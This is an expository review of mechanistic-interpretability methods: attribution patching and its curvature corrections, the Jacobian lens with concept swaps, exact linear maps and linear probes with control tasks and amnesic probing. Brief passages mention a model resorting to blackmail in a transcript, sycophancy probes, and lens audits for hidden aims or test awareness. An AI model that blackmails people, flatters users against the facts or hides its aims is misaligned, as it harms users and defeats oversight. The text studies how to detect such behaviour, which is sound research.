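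This success does not make EAP-IG a better estimate of individual patching effects. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that all the components change together along EAP-IG's path, so an edge's score includes interactions with changes elsewhere. Even for circuits, the choice of measure matters. MIB's score is higher when a circuit performs better on the task. Zhang and Wang also measured how far a circuit's performance deviated from the full model's. On that measure, EAP-IG did better than EAP for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B but slightly worse on all three tasks with Gemma-2-2B.

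Relevance patching (RelP; Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes as much compute as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. An ordinary derivative accounts for how this factor changes with $x$. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so the slope is $\Phi(x)$, the output divided by the input. It also holds constant the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream between layers. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a network's output over its inputs.

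On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP tracked real patching better than attribution patching did across eight models. The difference was most striking for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A few large errors can greatly lower such a correlation, and Nanda had already found that attribution patching did badly on the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, so its estimates may still have been useful in some layers of GPT-2 Large.

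Holding attention weights constant stops gradients from reaching the queries and keys, so the estimate leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. This omission may be small for some patches. When *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaced a model's whole hidden state, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect. The same study found that gradients taken halfway between the two activations gave estimates close to the true effect when the patch was at the readout position. In the sigmoid example, the halfway gradient gives an estimate of 0.27 in either direction, which is below the true effect of 0.498 but much closer to it than the endpoint estimates of 0.015 and 1.5.

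### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang start from the exact form of the error. Taylor's theorem splits the true effect into three parts:

$$F(h + \delta) - F(h) = \nabla F(h)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. In the second term, $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. This term measures curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ is at most $L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3 / 6$, where $L_3$ bounds how quickly the Hessian can change between the two activations. As the patch gets smaller, the remainder shrinks faster than the second-order term, so the second-order term accounts for most of the error when the patch is small.

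A program can calculate the curvature term without computing the full Hessian, which has almost 17 million entries for a residual-stream vector with 4,096 entries. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result to get the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. Another dot product with $\delta$ gives the curvature term. This takes one forward and two backward passes. The Hessian-vector correction adds half of the curvature term to the original estimate.

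The same calculation yields a warning signal. The reliability score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla F(h)^\top \delta|}.$$

A score near 0 means that the correction would be small relative to the estimate, while a score of 1 means that it would be as large as the estimate. For the sigmoid patch from 6 to 0, the score is about 3, which clearly indicates a large error, although the correction removes little of it. For the patch from 0 to 6, the score is 0 even though the estimate is three times too large.

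Splitting the patch into smaller steps reduces the error in both cases. The multi-step correction divides $\delta$ into $K$ equal parts, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each part, and adds up the results. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. With five steps, the sigmoid estimates become −0.488 and 0.508, both within about 2% of the true values.

Correcting with only the component's own curvature would take less computation, but Zhang and Wang found that it gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. For a neuron that applies an activation function $f$ to its input $z$, this local correction is $\frac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Most of the full curvature comes from what later layers do with the changed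 signal, and the neuron's own activation function gives almost no information about that.

The result also implies a limit on AtP\*, which corrects for saturation in only one nearby nonlinearity. In Zhang and Wang's reimplementation on Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons patched before their activation function. The one-step Hessian-vector correction reduced the errors to 1.0% for heads and 11.7% for neurons.

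The main comparison uses a stricter measure. It averages the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expresses it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The IOI prompts swap names, while the factual-recall prompts replace one token with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
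| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On IOI, the five-step correction removes most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the curvature at the starting point is misleading, and a single correction more than doubles the error. On factual recall, even the five-step correction barely reduces the error.

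Curvature alone does not seem to explain the remaining errors. Averaging the gradient over enough points along one component's path should bring the estimate as close as we like to the true effect. Yet for Pythia-410M on IOI, this method's error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. For Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, ten-point averaging and the five-step correction had errors of 40.57% and 40.66%. The two methods account for curvature differently but apparently give similar estimates, both far from the measured effects. Perhaps the estimate and the patch do not vary exactly the same thing in these experiments.

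Such errors can substantially change an attention head's rank. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small (L4H11) responds to repeated tokens, which helps the model detect that John appears twice in an IOI prompt. It ranks 7th of the 144 heads by true effect, with a score of 0.765, but attribution patching gives it a score of 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest.

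Attribution patching found all of the true top 20 except L4H11. The correction barely changed the overall rank correlation, from 0.568 to 0.567. An estimate can therefore rank components well overall and still leave an important head out of a circuit.

The reliability score is a rough filter. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The score worked much better for components with larger effects. Zhang and Wang propose running attribution patching on everything, computing the reliability score, and correcting only the components whose score is above a threshold. On GPT-2 IOI, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation.

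If the researcher has already singled out a component, it is simpler to patch it. Patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, whereas even the one-step correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes. The correction saves compute only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a shared calculation, but multiplying the Hessian by every component's change at once adds terms for the interactions between components, which are not part of the effect of patching one component alone.

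### Correcting estimates from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the extra compute to run real patches instead. Each exact measurement replaces one estimate and shows how wrong that estimate was. If other components have similar errors, the measurement can improve their estimates too. The method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts of the same kind.

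On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons tend to have the same sign. The researcher first patches a small sample of neurons, drawn evenly from those with large, medium and small estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unpatched neurons. The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. The researcher then uses the rest of the budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

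Zhang and colleagues tested this with 256 measurements per MLP layer. They compared the average error with the error when the same computing time was used only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer, the average error was lower by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject–verb agreement. It was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B.

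The sample needs to be representative because neurons with large estimates evidently have different errors from the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for Gemma-2-9B on IOI.

How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the task. For IOI on Gemma-2-9B, plain verification had to patch 2,416 neurons per layer to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, which took 16.4 seconds. Guided-AP reached 0.94% in 2.1 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, however, plain verification needed to patch only 32 neurons and took 0.4 seconds, a third of Guided-AP's time. On factual recall, Guided-AP's error stopped at 1.20%, above the 1% target.

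The version for many prompts relies instead on the same component tending to have similar errors from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads on a set of calibration prompts, recorded each head's average error, and added it to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any patching on the new prompts. Using the effects measured on the calibration prompts directly as the averages for the new prompts gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the estimates.

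But on IOI the correction made Qwen2.5-7B's averages 52% worse, and it gave no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. Calibration measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt first, so the recorded errors may not represent a head's usual error. Where the correction did help, it would take between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration used.

Zhang and colleagues also used the calibration data to choose which heads to patch on later prompts. With 16 patches per prompt, this lowered the error by 12% for Qwen3-8B on IOI, but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task and by about 20% for both models on factual recall. Patching the heads with the largest estimates often worked better when only a few heads could be patched.

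### When the estimate is good enough for screening

A researcher who only wants to find the most important components may not need any of these corrections. In the single-prompt experiments, patching the neurons with the largest estimates recovered nearly all of the true top ten with or without Guided-AP. Guided-AP mainly improved the estimates of the smaller effects.

Screening works best for small components. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. For neurons, it was 35.2% before the activation function but only 4.3% after it. A real patch has the same effect at either point, so the better estimate can be used without extra computation. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching whole layers directly, since there are usually few enough of them to make this practical. They suggest AtP\* for a single pair of prompts.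 For averages over many prompts, they suggest plain attribution patching for neurons, and adding exact attention weights for queries and keys.

Running the estimate in both directions partly protects against saturation, but it requires another backward pass. In the sigmoid example, the gradient at 6 makes the component look negligible, while the gradient at 0 makes it look too important, an overestimate that a real patch would then correct. In a real network, the two runs also differ in every other activation, so the two estimates are for slightly different patches. The check also fails if the gradient is small at both ends. A change from −6 to 6 raises the sigmoid by 0.995, but the gradient at either end gives an estimate of 0.03.

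A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter. To look for important components the screen missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that do not. If effects roughly add up, this gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the unchecked components. Over many prompts, the test can take much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt.

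## Jacobian methods and the Jacobian lens

Attribution patching requires a chosen output score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Choosing one is hard when the researcher does not yet know what the model is computing. The Jacobian from an earlier residual stream to the final one removes the need to choose, because it contains the gradient of every entry in the final vector. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into logits, gives a gradient for every token in the vocabulary, apart from the effect of a final rescaling step. Computing the Jacobian takes more compute than attribution patching, because each backward pass yields only one row and the final vector usually has thousands of entries.

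### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses such matrices to turn an activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the method and tested it mainly on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They start with a thousand passages of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text. For each passage, they differentiate the final residual stream at position $t'$ with respect to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. They do this for every $t$ and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards, then average over both positions and all the passages:

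$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\,t,\,t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}},$$

where $p$ is the passage and $L$ is the final layer. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$ from a new prompt, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's own last steps, normalization and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

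The words at the top of the list are those that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, on average across many contexts. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate results 21 and 42 reach the top of the list in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5, followed by the answer, 49.

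Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. If $v_w$ is the vector for token $w$, the token's score, ignoring normalization, is $v_w^\top h_\ell$. As in the three-unit example, this is a gradient times an activation, so the lens is a hybrid of gradient-based and activation-based methods. It uses the activation from the prompt under study and a gradient averaged over a thousand other passages.

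### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its use of the concept in that context. Suppose a model represents France with one direction, and a small increase along that direction changes four logits by the invented amounts below.

| Prompt | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "Europe" |
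|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most people in France speak | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France is on the continent of | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| For years she had wanted to visit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We would label this direction "Paris" from the first prompt alone, but "France" from the average over prompts, because its effects on the other words depend on the question and partly cancel out.

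But on the first prompt, the direction mainly affects "Paris". A high rank for "France" is evidence that the activation contains something that tends to make the model say "France", though it does not show what that part of the activation does on this prompt or that it caused the output.

Averaging can also remove an effect completely. If a direction raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, although it matters every time. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the size of the averaged response as

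$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the response in individual cases. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady the response is across later token positions and how consistent it is across contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with large effects of the same kind nearly everywhere. This would explain one of the stranger results on Sonnet 4.5. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" topped the lens's list in the middle of the copied text. A concept the model maintains throughout a sentence is likely to have a steady effect across positions. Information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, tends to cancel out. Ostrow and colleagues propose recovering it with variants of the lens that weight later positions differently.

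### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's final steps directly to an intermediate activation, which amounts to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. This works reasonably well in late layers, where little remains to be added to the residual stream, but less well in earlier layers, which may represent the same concept along a different direction. For each layer, the tuned lens trains a linear map and a constant bias to match the model's final predictions.

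In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Nanda (2026) explains why derivatives might work better than regression. Regression estimates what the final layer usually contains when the activation contains, for example, the concept of basketball, so it picks up associated concepts that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures what would change if the activation contained slightly more of the basketball concept. That change is too small to trigger the later processing, so the derivative mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

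Suppose, for example, that a "basketball" direction has strength 0 in most contexts and 3 in the rest. Each unit of strength raises the logit of "basketball" by 1. A later layer also raises the logit of "NBA" by 3 once the strength passes about 1.5, but its response is flat around both 0 and 3. Regression finds a slope of 1 for both words, whereas the derivative at both strengths is 1 for "basketball" and 0 for "NBA". Saturation, which makes attribution patching miss important components, here keeps the later inference, "NBA", out of the lens's reading. The drawback, as before, is that the lens doesn't show that removing the basketball direction would lower the logit of "NBA".

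The argument depends on how activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result called Stein's lemma to show that if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is the function from $h$ to the later state, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope that least-squares regression would find. In the basketball example, if the strength were Gaussian, it would sometimes fall on the steep part of the curve, and the large derivatives there would raise the average for "NBA" to the regression slope. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The lenses do behave differently in practice, but their training also contributes to this. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the linear part of the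 tuned lens was almost the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its bias, which is the same for every input.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. They scored each lens by its highest ranking of that concept in any layer, at one chosen position. The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantially on foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. On the Mars question, its top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

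The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want the lens to show intermediate steps. Their results on two-step questions support this view. Removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors for that concept.

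Evidence from other models points the same way but is more limited. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives one hand-picked example, in which a model describes "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere" while avoiding the word "ball". In a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied the language model Minerva-7B. In all four cases where only one of the two lenses succeeded, it was the J-lens, but four cases are too few for statistical significance ($p = 0.125$).

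### Swapping one concept for another

A word's presence in the list does not show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another inside the network. They take the J-lens vectors of the two words as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for vectors that are not at right angles. They then exchange the two coordinates to get $c'$ and write the result back:

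$$h' = h + V(c' - c).$$

If the two vectors were the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the swap would turn (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the intended new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another swap affected planning. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of Sonnet 4.5's couplet from "the coming fight" to "the morning light", including the word before the rhyme.

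The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

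Swaps work less reliably when the same concept is used to answer many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same for months, animals and number words. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

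Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a concept's effect the J-lens vectors account for. Each token has a J-lens vector, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of these vectors can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are non-negative combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

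Researchers estimated the direction of each intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions without using the lens. They took the average activation on prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of this direction typically carried 10% to 15% of its variance. Swapping that part alone produced the intended answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the effect on the answer therefore passed through the J-space, even though it held little of the variance. This agrees with a proof by Ostrow and colleagues that a direction favoured by the lens can explain any share of the variance in activations.

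A concept that ranks highly in the lens may play no part in a particular output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, then swapped the model's internal representation of that language for another, such as Spanish for French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do so. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so the lens reading alone could not show which output depended on it.

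### Replication on Qwen

Nanda and two co-workers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 passages. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that 10 passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. So few may suffice because a single 128-token passage contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

The results for foreign-language prompts and misspelled words held up. Scores were low on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but Nanda counts this result as a success because the test accepted only one word as correct and related words ranked well. When the model had to name an item it had chosen, swapping the item had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

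The most awkward result came from two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris differ by little more than a fixed "capital city" direction. The swaps on Qwen therefore do not rule out the simpler explanation that changing "France" also changes "Paris" directly. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, and finds the timing evidence from Sonnet 4.5 convincing on this point.

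### Limits of the readings

The lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. In a transcript where a model resorts to blackmail, the top entries include the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" for whole words. It averages the activations that occur just before a given word and adjusts for how activations vary in general. Using this lens to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens relies on correlation, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer too early. Neither version shows how concepts are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs.

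In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's lists are mostly unintelligible. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens misses what is there. Yan and colleagues offer a reason the lens might miss it. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the rest of the network as linear and from averaging local slopes both grow with the distance to the final layer.

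*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The R-lens changes the backward pass much as relevance patching does, holding normalization factors and part of each activation function constant. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared on the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. After "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 rather than layer 20. Removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did, which suggests that the early readings reflect more than word association. At least part of the J-lens's failure on early layers is therefore due to the lens itself. Readings did not improve in the smallest models tested.

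Some readings in the middle layers also make no sense, and Nanda expects many false positives, though nobody has measured how many. The averaged derivatives may be one source of noise. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) points out that a Jacobian includes derivatives along the surface where activations lie as well as derivatives in directions that lead off it. Training may do little to determine the derivatives that lead off the surface, as with image classifiers. Nanda recommends the lens for generating hypotheses and considers it less useful for confirming them. This limitation matters particularly in audits for hidden aims or awareness of being tested, another use of the lens that Gurnee and colleagues explore.

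Errors in a J-lens vector matter more when intervening on activations than when reading them. Suppose the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the direction the model uses for a concept. The concept's score is then 70% of what it should be, but the concept may still rank near the top of the list. Removing the J-lens vector from the activation, however, leaves 51% of the concept in place and adds an unrelated component half as large as the original. In Minerva-7B, erasing the J-lens direction for a false answer corrected 11 responses in a set of 25 prompts and made three worse, while erasing control directions corrected none. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* concludes that the lens is mainly useful for reading.

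Pairs of positions also contribute unequally to the average over all later positions. Yan and colleagues measured each pair's strength by the squared size of its Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the strong pairs link a position to itself or to the positions just after it, especially in later layers. The others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. To see what each group contributes, Yan and colleagues built lenses for Qwen3-8B from different subsets of pairs and averaged the results over the same six kinds of task.

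| Position pairs in the average | Final layers already showing the next token | Score for finding intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Same-position pairs, which concern only the next token, achieve 91% of the full lens's score for intermediate concepts. The lens is therefore biased towards what the model is about to say, even though its definition covers the whole remaining passage. Later positions still help, since in tests on Sonnet 4.5, variants restricted to the same position only slightly outperformed the logit lens. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's lead to later tokens.

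### Exact linear maps for one input

A different Jacobian method gives up averaging and reproduces a single output exactly. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses the fact that many transformer operations have the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. In attention, for example, the attention weights multiply vectors that are linear in the input. Golden holds every $A(x)$ at the value it takes on one prompt and then differentiates. The resulting "detached" Jacobian has one matrix $J_i^{+}$ for each input token, and the model's final vector is

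$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. For models as large as Qwen 3 14B, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output at all well.

The activation function Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, shows the difference. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The detached slope, which holds $\sigma(x)$ constant, is 0.881, and $0.881 \times 2$ is exactly the output. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and $1.091 \times 2 = 2.182$, which is too high. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the detached slope predicts 0.088.

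The matrices can therefore reconstruct the output exactly without describing how it would respond to a change. They are also computed with the attention weights held fixed, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Exact reconstruction doesn't identify a unique explanation either, because infinitely many matrices turn a given input vector into a given output vector. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different even at a nearby input, and that researchers must recompute it for every prompt.

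The matrices can still be informative. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions in Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". In pilot tests, Golden used matrices from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer unrelated prompts. One of these, "Here is a painting of the", was then completed with "Golden Gate Bridge". This steering result is evidence that the matrices capture something the model can use, which their accuracy on the original prompt could not show.

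## Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations. It needs only recorded activations and labels, not the derivatives of the network that attribution patching and the Jacobian lens rely on.

### Building a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three behaviours, including sycophancy, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In each sycophancy example, a professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's view. One professor believes that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees, and the candid reply places Bishkek in Kyrgyzstan. Bajwa and Poesio ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,368 examples with each kind of reply and recorded the activations at one layer for the reply's tokens. A researcher can get one vector $h$ per example by averaging the activations over those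 tokens or by using only the last token's activation.

The next step is to find a direction $w$ in activation space. Logistic regression searches for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that bring

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

as close as possible to 1 for sycophantic replies and 0 for candid ones, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The difference of means requires no search. It subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other:

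$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

In both cases, the score of a new activation is $w^\top h$.

Bajwa and Poesio tested the probes on 347 held-out examples per class and on a separate set of arithmetic claims such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5". They report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

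The choice of examples also affects what a probe detects. In 29% of the candid examples, the professor is right, so the candid reply agrees. If candid replies had always disagreed, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting agreement.

High accuracy on held-out data shows that a linear function of the activations can recover the property, or something that closely tracks it in those data. It does not show that the model uses the property. Low accuracy is weak evidence that the property is absent, because the network may encode it nonlinearly or the probe may have been trained on too few examples.

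### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn the task on its own. If the activations identify each word, for example, the probe can memorize that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the model represents nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags, from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

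| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorizes a lot. Shrinking the hidden layer helped reliably, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not.

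Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may come from word identity being easier to decode from that layer.

Later work questioned how much the control can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best possible solver of a control task is a pure memorizer, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the control task, while in real English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. This probe reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags depends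 on the activations as well as the probe, since memorizing a word's tag is easy only if the activations identify the word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it does not prove that the activations lack the property.

### Removing the information

Control tasks do not address whether the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information and measuring the change in behaviour. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the deletion is

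$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves an activation with no component along $w$. A new classifier can often still find the property in what remains, so they trained another probe, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the main experiment, the words were visible to the model, and it identified about 94% of them before any directions were deleted. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

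| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
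| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that always guessing the same answer would achieve, yet deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Coarse parts of speech were only somewhat easier to detect than phrase boundaries, but deleting them lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero, although six is too few to estimate it well.

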